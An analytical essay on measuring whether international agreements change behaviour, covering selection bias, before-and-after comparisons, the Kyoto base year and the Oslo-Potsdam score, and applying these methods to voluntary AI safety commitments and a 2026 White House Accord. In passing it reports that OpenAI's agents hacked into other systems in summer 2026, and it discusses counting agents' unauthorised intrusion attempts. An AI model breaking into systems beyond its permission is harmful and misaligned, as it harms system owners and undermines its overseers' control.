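Matching doesn't settle the dispute, since two countries with the same record can have different plans. Suppose one decides to abolish its restrictions next year and signs for that reason, while the other makes no such decision and doesn't sign. The matched comparison would count the first country's reform as an effect of the treaty, even though it would have happened anyway. This mistake is quite likely with Article VIII because the IMF generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions. The article seems to have had some effect,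 at least at first, but nobody has established how large it was. The highest of these estimates, 27 points, is only a little over half of the 50-point gap in the raw data.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop countries from seeking nuclear weapons?

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has the same selection problem. It requires member states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept international inspections. Some of these states joined because they had no interest in such weapons and wanted help with civilian nuclear technology. Others may have wanted the bomb but joined under pressure from allies, and then found a secret programme too difficult or dangerous. Membership alone doesn't show which group a state belongs to, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it.

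*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews how researchers have dealt with this. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on these studies with matching. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood and looked similar on other measures. In the matched data, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

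If those yearly chances stayed constant and each year were independent, about half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within a decade, compared with about 11% of members. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their result.

However, a secret desire for nuclear weapons could be that strong, because it directly affects whether a country starts a programme and may also affect whether it joins the treaty. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can also change the results. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far but warns that statistics alone may be unable to settle the question. I think this assessment of the evidence is about right, and the treaty probably did reduce proliferation.

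### What have companies disclosed about the 2023 commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a compliance record for AI agreements. The researchers scored the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find security flaws or reports the limitations of its models. A company earned a point for an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in documents it had published by the end of 2024.

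The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Early signatories tended to score higher, and the top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

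These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing, since publishing the details could help an attacker. Other companies on the list mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A score of zero could therefore reflect neglect, secrecy or a promise that hardly applied to the company.

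The scores also can't show whether signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' behavior before the commitments, or score any companies that never signed. Their automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first group signed and a year and a half before Apple did. A company could therefore earn points for things it did before signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they would have without it.

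Selection could easily explain why the early signatories scored higher. The first seven included most of the leading developers, which already had large research teams and published long reports on their models. Forum membership may also raise a company's score directly, because two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

Some of the commitments also required less than they seem to. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model released at the time. A company whose models never passed that level could have kept many of its promises by doing nothing. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The Seoul commitments of 2024 let each company decide which risks would be intolerable, so a company could set a threshold it never expected to reach.

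### How deep is the White House Accord?

All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI had already made the 2023 commitments. Those commitments included testing whether a model could carry out cyberattacks or control other systems on its own. The Accord's internal controls and internal checking team therefore overlap heavily with what most signatories had promised three years earlier.

Stopping models from hacking into other systems would be a real improvement on conditions in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had done so. But OpenAI had strong reasons to fix that problem with or without the Accord. The requirement looks fairly deep compared with conditions on the day of signing, but much shallower compared with what OpenAI would probably have done anyway.

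The outside auditor is probably the largest change. Outside testers under the 2023 commitments examine models, whereas an auditor under the Accord has to check whether the company's own controls work. The independent board committee may also be new for some signatories, though a company can set one up cheaply. Even these requirements are shallow as written because the Accord leaves their standards open, and some companies might have met them anyway to satisfy investors.

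The Accord probably requires modest changes in what companies adopt, mainly an audit contract and perhaps a committee, and very little change in how they train and release models. This estimate is rough because it depends on plans the companies have not published. It would be too low if the auditors are demanding or if the government later makes the four layers compulsory.

The Accord also seems unlikely to screen or constrain companies much. Signing it required no legislative vote and no prior reforms, so even a company with no intention of changing could join. Breaking it carries no legal penalty, so the main deterrent is damage to a company's reputation. Simmons describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law. Violating a voluntary accord may not provoke the same reaction.

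All six companies could easily be complying fully by early 2027. That would be weak evidence that the Accord had changed their behaviour, and even weaker evidence that they would keep a deeper agreement, such as one to slow training. A company that secretly broke such an agreement could gain a lead over every rival that kept it, and the more the agreement slowed those rivals, the larger the lead would be.

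## Why does comparing before and after mislead?

Compliance is weak evidence of an agreement's effect, so an evaluator may look instead at how companies' conduct changed after they signed. The simplest way is to compare the last figure before the agreement with a later one. This treats the earlier figure as the no-agreement baseline, which is right only if the figure would otherwise have stayed the same.

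### Trends that were already under way

In the invented example of outside testing, the share of models tested rose from 40% to 70% in the two years after companies signed. Suppose it had risen from 15% to 40% in the two years before they signed. At that rate, 12.5 points a year, it would have reached the baseline of 65% in the next two years without the agreement.

Interrupted time series analysis is the formal version of this reasoning, and medical researchers often use it to evaluate new laws. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give a step-by-step guide. The equation is

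Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X.

Y is the outcome at time T, and T₀ is the date of the agreement. X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₀ is the level at the start of the record, and β₁ is the slope before the agreement. β₂ is any sudden change in level when the agreement begins, and β₃ is any change in slope from then on. The no-agreement baseline is the pre-agreement trend continued, β₀ + β₁T, so the estimated effect is β₂ + β₃(T − T₀).

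The guide originally had T instead of (T − T₀) in the last term, an error that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) fixed in a corrigendum. The difference matters when interpreting the results. Suppose the agreement in the example caused no jump but made the share rise 2.5 points a year faster. With the original equation and a record that starts two years before signing, β₂ would be −5. An evaluator might then wrongly report that testing fell by 5 points when companies signed.

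The extra 5 points after two years could be an immediate jump or a gradual gain of 2.5 points a year. By the fourth year, the jump would still add 5 points, while the gradual gain would add 10. A figure from the first year would help tell them apart, because the share would then be 57.5% with the jump and 55% with the gradual gain. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise evaluators to decide which pattern they expect before they look at the results. If evaluators choose whichever pattern fits best, they are more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

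All of this assumes that the old trend would have continued. It can't continue forever, since the share in the example would pass 100% in the fifth year. A bigger problem is that something else may change the trend soon after the agreement. If testing had been flat at 40% until companies signed, and large customers began to insist on outside tests a month later, the equation would count all 30 points as the agreement's effect.

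### Which trend should an evaluator continue?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) published three estimates of how quickly the best models' time horizons were doubling, which differ only in the year the trend starts.

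| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In a hypothetical example, governments agree to slow AI development, and the time horizon grows 5.3-fold in the following year. That is a large slowdown compared with the trend since 2024, a modest slowdown compared with the trend since 2023, and a speed-up compared with the trend since 2019. Three evaluators using the same data and the same equation would reach different conclusions because they chose different starting years for the trend.

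Even people who agreed on a starting year could disagree about whether growth had slowed. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of 10.6-fold to 4.8-fold a year. A result of 5.3-fold lies inside that range, so it could be a slowdown or a slight speed-up. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, or 4.6-fold growth a year, so 5.3-fold would have been faster than the trend.

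Some other sources of error matter less than the choice of starting year, since moving it from 2024 to 2019 more than doubles METR's estimate of the doubling time. The estimate also depends on how long people take to do each task, which is uncertain because few people attempted some tasks and nobody completed others. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

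A long record gives more observations, but it may include years when development worked differently. I would give the trend since 2019 the least weight because growth has sped up since then, though the trend since 2024 rests on few models. An evaluator should choose the main baseline before seeing any results, then also report the results under the others. Anthropic has done something similar for a different purpose. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one threshold in the company's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. People can still argue over what counts as "sustained" or "much", but they can't quietly switch to a slower period as the baseline.

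### A sudden jump or a steeper slope?

It can be hard to tell a change of level from a change of slope, as with Anthropic's own test scores. METR spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 studying how fast its models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

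In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that the slope became only 1.4 times as steep. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) also fitted a jump at Mythos and got a slope 1.63 times as steep. The result also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change of slope, but argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule this out.

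These readings give different baselines for judging any future agreement. METR's steeper line rises by about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, while Ord's reading implies about 21. If Anthropic agreed to slow down and its scores then rose by 21 points in a year, the agreement would seem to have worked very well on METR's reading but to have had no effect on Ord's.

If a safety agreement had taken effect in October 2025, the equation would have counted the doubling in the speed of development as its effect. There are at least two better explanations. METR's is that AI was speeding up the research. The other is from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, where nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time that models trained to reason at length appeared. Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later. METR's *Independent Assessment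 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle this because, as it acknowledges, Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The choice of data series can also change the answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's trend with OpenAI's data on the research tasks its models complete internally. From June to October 2026, the length of those tasks grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. The White House Accord came near the end of that period. Anyone who used METR's trend as the baseline for OpenAI's internal work could find a slowdown and attribute it to the Accord, even though more than three months of the period came before the Accord.

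### Agreements tend to follow bad periods

Suppose a government counts serious AI incidents every quarter and finds 4, 5, 4 and then 11. Alarmed by the 11, companies sign a safety agreement, and in the next quarter there are 5 incidents. The signatories will probably point out that incidents have fallen by 55%, but 5 is slightly more than the average of 4.3 in the three quarters before the bad one.

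Part of any quarter's incident count is luck. A quarter is unusually bad partly because several things happened to go wrong at once, and there is no reason to expect the same bad luck in the next quarter. The count therefore tends to fall after a bad quarter even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can happen without a confounder.

Suppose incidents occur independently at an average rate of 6 a quarter, the average for the four quarters before the agreement. A quarter with 11 or more would then occur by chance about once every six years, and the next quarter would have about a 96% chance of fewer than 11. Even without an agreement, we would expect the count to fall from 11 to 6. This accounts for 5 of the actual drop of 6, and the remaining drop of 1 is well within the normal variation between quarters.

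The 11 might also be the start of a lasting rise, for instance because companies had begun to use more capable agents. In that case the count would have stayed near 11 or gone higher without the agreement, and a fall to 5 would be a large effect. We can't tell which is true from four quarters of data. Several years of earlier counts would help, since they would show whether similar spikes had come and gone. Following the count for longer after the agreement would also help, although other causes would then have more time to affect it.

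The White House Accord followed the hacking incidents of summer 2026. If there are fewer incidents in the winter, that will be weak evidence that the Accord worked, even without considering what else the companies did in response to the incidents.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when it includes an unusually good or slow period. According to Infobae, METR warned that the growth in Anthropic's scores from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If it was, some of the later acceleration was a return to normal, and an agreement signed at the end of the slow period would have seemed to speed up development.

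### Kyoto and the choice of 1990

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in December 1997. It set legally binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 38 countries, mostly rich ones plus Russia and other formerly communist countries of eastern Europe. According to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, these countries' combined emissions in 2008 to 2012 had to be 5.2% below the 1990 level. Each country had its own limit and could sell any unused part to another.

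The communist economies of eastern Europe collapsed after 1990, and factories that had burned large amounts of coal and gas closed or cut production. By 1994, three years before the treaty existed, its future members had reduced their emissions by 11.2%, more than twice what it would later require. If the two percentages cover the same countries, emissions could have risen by almost 7% from their 1994 level without missing the joint target.

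How successful the treaty looks depends heavily on the base year. Climate Foresight puts the final reduction at between 7% and 12.5% compared with 1990. Measured from 1994, the same emissions would range from a fall of about 1.5% to a rise of almost 5%. A later base year is not necessarily fairer, because emissions in eastern Europe might have risen a good deal as its economies recovered. Keeping them near the 1994 level could then have been a real achievement.

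*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) identifies the sources of the apparent success. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their limits, and those nine complied by obtaining allowances or credits. Together, the 36 countries beat their target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. About 2.2 billion tonnes of that was "hot air", meaning allowances that formerly communist countries held beyond what they would have emitted anyway.

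Even without the hot air, the countries would have beaten the target by about 0.2 billion tonnes. But that figure leaves out the United States, which never ratified the treaty, and Canada, which withdrew from it. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that including both would have reduced the margin by 1 billion tonnes. If the two adjustments can be added together, removing the hot air and including both countries would have left a shortfall of about 0.8 billion tonnes.

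The financial crisis of 2008 also reduced emissions just as the period that counted toward the targets began. The economist Ralph Winkler told Climate Foresight, in *No, it wasn't successful*, that the countries met their joint target "more by coincidence". Studies that compare them with countries without targets disagree about whether the treaty had any effect. Kyoto's compliance record and the fall in emissions since 1990 are therefore both poor guides to the treaty's effect.

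An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power for training in 2026 and cuts this to 70 by 2028 to save money. An agreement then limits the developer to 90% of its 2026 level, or 90 units. The developer already complies, with 20 units to spare. If the agreement also lets developers trade allowances, the developer can sell those 20 units to a rival, which may then train larger models than it could have if the limit had been based on the 2028 level.

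### When before-and-after evidence is good enough

*Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) describes interrupted time series as arguably the "next best" method when a randomised trial is not possible. The method works well when there are many observations, the change has a clear date, the earlier trend is stable and nothing else important happens at the same time. The outcome should also respond quickly or after a known delay, and the way it is recorded should stay the same throughout.

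Italy's smoking ban, which Lopez Bernal and colleagues use as their example, is close to an ideal case for comparing before and after. The ban took effect nationwide on 10 January 2005. Researchers had 59 months of data on hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, with at least 600 admissions each month, and medical reasons to expect a quick change. Admissions fell by about 11%, with a confidence interval of roughly 5% to 16%. Even so, the fall could have had another cause, because hospitals had been gradually adopting a new test for heart damage since 2000.

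I know of no public AI series that meets all these conditions. METR's January update covered only 14 models, at irregular intervals, and its tasks can no longer reliably measure the longest horizons. The trend has also changed within the few years on record. Anthropic's index has similar breaks, and some of its scores are less independent than they look. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models seem to be versions of models Anthropic had already made public, so they add less information than two new models would.

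Nvidia's quarterly accounts go back many years, but they measure chip sales rather than safety. Incident counts are closer to what a safety agreement is meant to change. But serious incidents are rare, and several can come from one mistake, so the counts vary even more than in the invented example.

The dates of the agreements are a problem too. Companies joined the 2023 commitments at different times over a year, so no single date separates before from after. The Accord has an exact date, but it came just after the summer's incidents and in the same month as the agreement between Washington and Beijing, so any change that autumn has several plausible causes.

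Records inside the companies may be more useful. A developer could count how many times each day its security systems stop an AI agent from entering a system without permission, which would give hundreds of observations before and after a signing. But the counts would be comparable only if monitoring stayed the same, and the Accord commits companies to monitoring their models. If they monitor more closely after signing, they may record more attempts even if their agents make fewer.

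## How can the world without the agreement be modelled?

To model the world without the agreement, an evaluator starts from an explanation of the parties' interests, or of the physical system they affect, and works out what would have happened if nobody had signed. Extending an old trend requires no such explanation, but it leaves out new influences, such as large customers who begin to insist on outside tests. A model can include these influences, though the evaluator has to make assumptions about motives and costs that are often hard to check.

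### A score between no effect and the best possible result

In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal explain a formula that compares what happened under an agreement with the no-agreement baseline and with the "collective optimum", which is what a perfect agreement would have achieved. All three figures are in the same units.

score = (actual − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

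A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything possible. In the invented example of outside testing, signatories test 70% of their models. Suppose the optimum is 90%, because some models are so weak that testing them costs more than it is worth.

| Share tested without the agreement | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 0.33 |
| 65% | 5 points | 0.20 |
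| 70% | none | 0 |

Two evaluators whose baselines differ by 10 points could therefore disagree about whether the agreement achieved a third of what was possible or nothing. The optimum also affects the score. With a baseline of 65%, an optimum of 80% gives 0.33 and an optimum of 100% gives 0.14. But changing the optimum can't turn an effect into no effect, as long as the optimum stays above the baseline.

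An agreement's own target makes a poor optimum, because negotiators tend to choose targets that the parties can easily meet. If the companies had promised to test 70% of their models, using that target as the optimum would give them a perfect score for raising the share tested by 5 percentage points.

### The European agreements on acid rain

Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations and vehicles drift across borders and acidify lakes and soils. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required them to keep their nitrogen oxide emissions in 1994 at or below the 1987 level.

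In *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Helm and Sprinz estimated the baseline by asking experts how far each government would have cut emissions on its own. For sulphur, teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities. A specialist who had followed the agreements for many years answered the same question for all the countries, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the two sets of estimates where they differed. For nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's estimates.

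They then used game theory to derive the optimum from the baseline. In their model, a country that acts alone keeps cutting until removing one more tonne would cost more than the damage that tonne does at home. It ignores the damage abroad. Together, the countries would do best if each also counted the damage to the others. For country i, the two conditions are

acting alone: MCᵢ = tᵢᵢ × MDᵢ

acting together: MCᵢ = tᵢ₁ × MD₁ + tᵢ₂ × MD₂ + … + tᵢₙ × MDₙ.

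MCᵢ is the cost of removing one more tonne, and tᵢⱼ is the share of country i's emissions that lands in country j. MDⱼ is the damage that one more tonne does in country j, weighted by the political influence of those who care about it.

Nobody had reliable figures for MD, so Helm and Sprinz inferred them from the experts' baseline. They assumed that a self-interested country would stop cutting pollution at that baseline. An existing computer model of pollution control gave the cost of the last tonne removed at that point. If the country stopped there, its government must have valued the damage that tonne would have done at home at about the same amount. Repeating this for every country gave the values needed to calculate the optimum.

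An invented case with two identical countries shows how this works. Half of each country's sulphur falls on the other. Removing the first 1% of emissions costs $1 million, the second costs $2 million, and so on. The experts say that each country would have cut 20% alone, so the last 1% would have cost $20 million and prevented $20 million of damage at home. It would also have prevented $20 million of damage abroad, for a total benefit of $40 million. If the damage per tonne is constant, each country should cut 40%. An actual cut of 25% then scores (25 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.25.

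If the experts had said 22% instead, the optimum would have been 44% and the score 3/22, or 0.14. A two-point change in the experts' guess nearly halves the score, because the guess determines both bounds.

For all the countries together, Helm and Sprinz found the following.

| | Cut without the agreements | Actual cut | Optimal cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 |
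| Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 |

On these estimates, most of the fall in sulphur emissions would have happened anyway. The 41% fall expected without the agreements is larger than the 30% cut that the Helsinki Protocol required, so an average country could have complied without changing its plans. The agreements still had an effect, since emissions fell by another 8 percentage points.

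The method also allows for effects on countries that didn't sign. Spain stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol but cut its sulphur emissions by 38%, and the experts thought it would have cut them by only 23% without the wider system of European air agreements. Another researcher, Marc Levy, used qualitative evidence and reached a different conclusion about Spain, so this apparent spillover is uncertain.

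Some countries cut more than the optimum, such as Norway, which cut sulphur by 74% when its optimum was 70%. Much of the pollution that lands in Norway comes from abroad, so under a perfect agreement its neighbours would have cut more and Norway would have needed to do less.

Helm and Sprinz tested how much the scores depend on small errors. If the actual cut were one point larger, the overall score would rise by 0.05 for sulphur and 0.10 for nitrogen oxides. Some countries' scores are much less stable. Bulgaria's baseline and optimum for nitrogen oxides are only one point apart, so a one-point error could change its score from 0 to 1 or beyond.

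The main results assume that each extra tonne does more harm when pollution is already high. If every tonne instead does the same harm, the optimal cuts rise to 76% for sulphur and 45% for nitrogen oxides, and the scores fall to 0.24 and 0.11. The estimated effects remain 8 and 3 points, because this assumption affects only the optimum. Those effects depend entirely on the experts' baseline, so if the specialist's estimate for nitrogen oxides was 3 points too low, the agreements had no effect on those emissions.

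### Young's objections to the score

The political scientist Oran Young criticised this approach in *Inferences and Indices* (2001). Helm and Sprinz treat the world without an agreement as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no country can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. One of Young's objections is that many games have several such equilibria, and game theory often can't determine which one would occur. Hovi and colleagues accept this. Stricter definitions of equilibrium rule out some equilibria, such as those that depend on empty threats, but several may still remain.

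Young also argued that a Nash equilibrium is a worst case that leaves no room for cooperation, so using it as the baseline exaggerates what agreements achieve. Hovi and colleagues replied that some equilibria involve a good deal of cooperation, and that the experts knew how far countries were already cooperating and could allow for it. This is a reasonable defence of the baseline, but it creates a problem for the optimum. If the experts' figure includes cuts that a country would have made partly for its neighbours' sake, Helm and Sprinz's method treats those cuts as evidence of damage at home. The method then overestimates the damage and sets the optimum too high, which makes the score too low.

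A game between governments also leaves out population growth, new technology and many other things that affect pollution. Hovi and colleagues answer that every theory in political science is incomplete, and that Young offers no better theory. They also argue that researchers often only need to compare agreements with each other, so inaccurate baselines may not matter if the errors are similar.

However, even equal errors can distort such comparisons. Suppose the baselines for both European pollutants are 3 points too high and the optima are correct. Correcting the baselines gives scores of (49 − 38)/(62 − 38) = 0.46 for sulphur and (14 − 8)/(21 − 8) = 0.46 for nitrogen, so the sulphur agreement's apparent advantage disappears. A reliable ranking would also be little help to someone who wants to know whether one particular agreement worked.

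Young's other main criticism was of the optimum, which people with different values will define differently. The optimum also usually covers only the problem the agreement was meant to solve. An AI agreement could raise testing to the ideal level while driving small developers out of business, and the score would not reflect that loss. Hovi and colleagues agree that the choice of optimum depends on values, but they think evaluators can use the formula with whichever optimum they choose.

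In a later exchange, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) called their method "imperfect" rather than "fundamentally flawed" (*Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*). For AI agreements, it would be sensible to report the estimated effect first, with a range, and treat the score as secondary, because the effect needs only a baseline, while the score also needs an optimum that people may never agree on.

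Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, points out that the score also handles time badly. If two agreements each raised testing by 5 points within two years, one in the first month and the other in the last, they would get the same score, even though the first led to many more tests. Grundig proposes measuring the whole period in which an agreement operates. He would also count the effects of today's policies on later periods and what the parties lose while they negotiate. For example, if companies take three years to agree on outside testing, the models they release during those years go without the extra tests.

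### Did the Montreal Protocol save the ozone layer?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and solvents. They damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1999, and later agreed to end production almost completely.

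Atmospheric scientists have estimated the benefits of the Montreal Protocol with "world avoided" simulations, which assume that CFC use would have kept growing and calculate what the extra emissions would have done to the ozone layer. Even excellent physics can't determine how fast CFC use would have grown. At 3% a year, for example, CFC use would have more than quadrupled in fifty years. If governments or companies would have cut back without a treaty, the simulations overstate the treaty's benefits.

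Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, looked at the behaviour of governments instead. They found that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with a Nash equilibrium, in which each country cuts only as much as suits it. Richer countries made larger cuts, as one would expect if they were willing to pay more to protect the ozone layer. But cooperating governments may also ask richer countries to do more, so this pattern doesn't rule out an effect of the treaty or its negotiations.

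The data are also in dispute. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, Wagner (2009) found that many of the emissions figures were estimates made to fill gaps, and that they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. He argued that the way these gaps were filled may have created the link between income and cuts. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied that governments at the time were responding to the same figures. That may justify using the figures to describe what governments believed about one another, but it doesn't show that the cuts happened, so the original result is fairly weak evidence.

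Theory also gives a reason to doubt that treaties with many members change much. A country that stays out still benefits from other countries' cuts, so many countries will join only if the cuts are cheap compared with their own benefits. But if the cuts are that cheap, countries would mostly have made them anyway. The economist Scott Barrett concluded from a model of this problem that the Montreal Protocol may not have done much good.

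Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, modelled CFC production without the Montreal Protocol. They used data from about 30 countries for 1976 to 1988, when governments mostly managed CFCs on their own. A country's production rose with income until income reached about $16,000 per person, in 1986 dollars, and then began to fall. Most poor countries were far below that level, so their production would have kept growing for decades. In the projection, world production triples in fifty years, growing about 2.2% a year.

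This projection probably exaggerates the growth because it continues a pattern from years when the extent of the damage was still uncertain. Stronger evidence might have persuaded more governments to act alone. Longden (2014), in *Going Forward by Looking Backwards on the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, attributes the treaty's success partly to earlier national laws, support from industry and affordable substitutes for CFCs, all of which are left out of a model based only on income.

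But the treaty may have caused some of the progress on substitutes. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared patents on CFC substitutes with patents on molecules that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes increased substantially relative to the others. If the treaty led to cheaper substitutes, then those substitutes are a mediator, and a no-agreement baseline shouldn't assume that they would have arrived on the same date.

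Murdoch and Sandler could be right about the early cuts even if the treaty prevented a large increase later. Suppose that rich countries produce 80 units of CFCs a year and poor countries produce 20. The rich countries halve their production within five years for their own reasons, while production in the poor countries grows by 5% a year. A treaty exempts the poor countries for ten years and then ends all production. After five years, the world produces about 66 units a year with or without the treaty, so the treaty did not cause the fall of about a third. After fifty years, the world produces none with the treaty and about 270 units a year without it.

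The Montreal Protocol probably had a very large effect in the long run, although its exact size is unknown. The early cuts by rich countries are poor evidence for or against that effect. Similarly, the first signatories of an AI agreement may do little that they had not already planned, but its rules could still matter a lot once cheaper computing power allows many more companies to build dangerous models.

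### What a model of AI developers would need

Much of the harm from a flawed AI model falls on people other than its developer, just as a country's pollution can drift abroad. A model of the world without the agreement would need to estimate how much of that harm the developer expects to bear through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, and to account for what customers want. Suppose testing an AI model costs $1 million and prevents an expected $3 million of harm, of which the developer would bear a quarter. Testing saves the developer only $750,000, so it doesn't test. If customers will pay $500,000 more for a tested model, testing becomes worthwhile for the developer even without an agreement.

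How much safety work companies would do without an agreement probably depends on the type of work. Model weights are a company's own property, so it would do a good deal to protect them anyway. It has less reason to delay a release on its own, because it would bear most of the loss and its rivals may gain. An agreement to delay releases could therefore change conduct more than an agreement on security, though it's also harder to sustain.

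Rivals' responses make the baseline especially uncertain. Suppose two developers can each test their models thoroughly or rush them out. The numbers below show each developer's gain in millions of dollars.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 2 |
| Developer rushes | 8 | 6 |

Each developer does better by making the same choice as its rival, so both testing and both rushing are Nash equilibria. If both would have rushed without an agreement, one that gives each developer confidence that the other will test could raise the share of their models that are tested from none to all. If both would have tested anyway, the agreement would have no effect. Even with every number in the table, an evaluator couldn't tell which baseline is right without evidence about what each developer expected the other to do.

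A model of the pace of AI development would also need forecasts of chip supply and of improvements in training methods. Some of this information is public, such as the purchase commitments Nvidia made before anyone signed the White House Accord. Its November revenue forecast is less useful because Nvidia issued it after the signing. Forecasts of how long AI systems can work on their own could help model the pace of development, but they don't predict how much companies will test their models or how well companies will guard them.

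No published model appears to estimate what companies would have done without the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments or the Accord. The closest is probably a forecast by the bank Jefferies of how much revenue Nvidia might lose because of November's export rule. It compares a world with a policy to a world without it, but the policy is an export control and the outcome it forecasts is sales.

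### Why forecasts should come before the agreement

An evaluator without a full model can still ask experts for a baseline, as Helm and Sprinz did. But their experts were judging events that had already happened. People who know the outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, and those who worked on an agreement may want to believe that it mattered. Someone who knows that testing reached 70% may find it hard to say what they would have expected without the agreement.

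A forecast recorded before the result is known can't be influenced by it. It also lets an evaluator check how accurate the forecasters usually are. If their two-year forecasts of similar figures typically miss by 8 points, a result 5 points above their baseline is weak evidence of an effect. An evaluator should keep the individual answers as well as the average, since an average of 65% means much less if the answers range from 45% to 85%.

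The forecasters must predict what would happen without the agreement. Otherwise, they will include part of its expected effect. Suppose they think that testing will reach 70% with an agreement and 65% without one, and that an agreement has an even chance of happening. Their overall forecast is

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 65 = 67.5%.

If companies then sign and testing reaches 70%, using this forecast as the baseline makes the effect look like 2.5 points instead of 5.

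Asking forecasters what will happen "if nobody signs" can also produce a misleading baseline. A forecaster may reason that companies would refuse to sign only if there had been no serious incidents, and that without incidents they would also test less. The forecast might then be 55%, which is too low for a world in which incidents did occur. The question should keep the incidents, customers and government policies the same and remove only the agreement.

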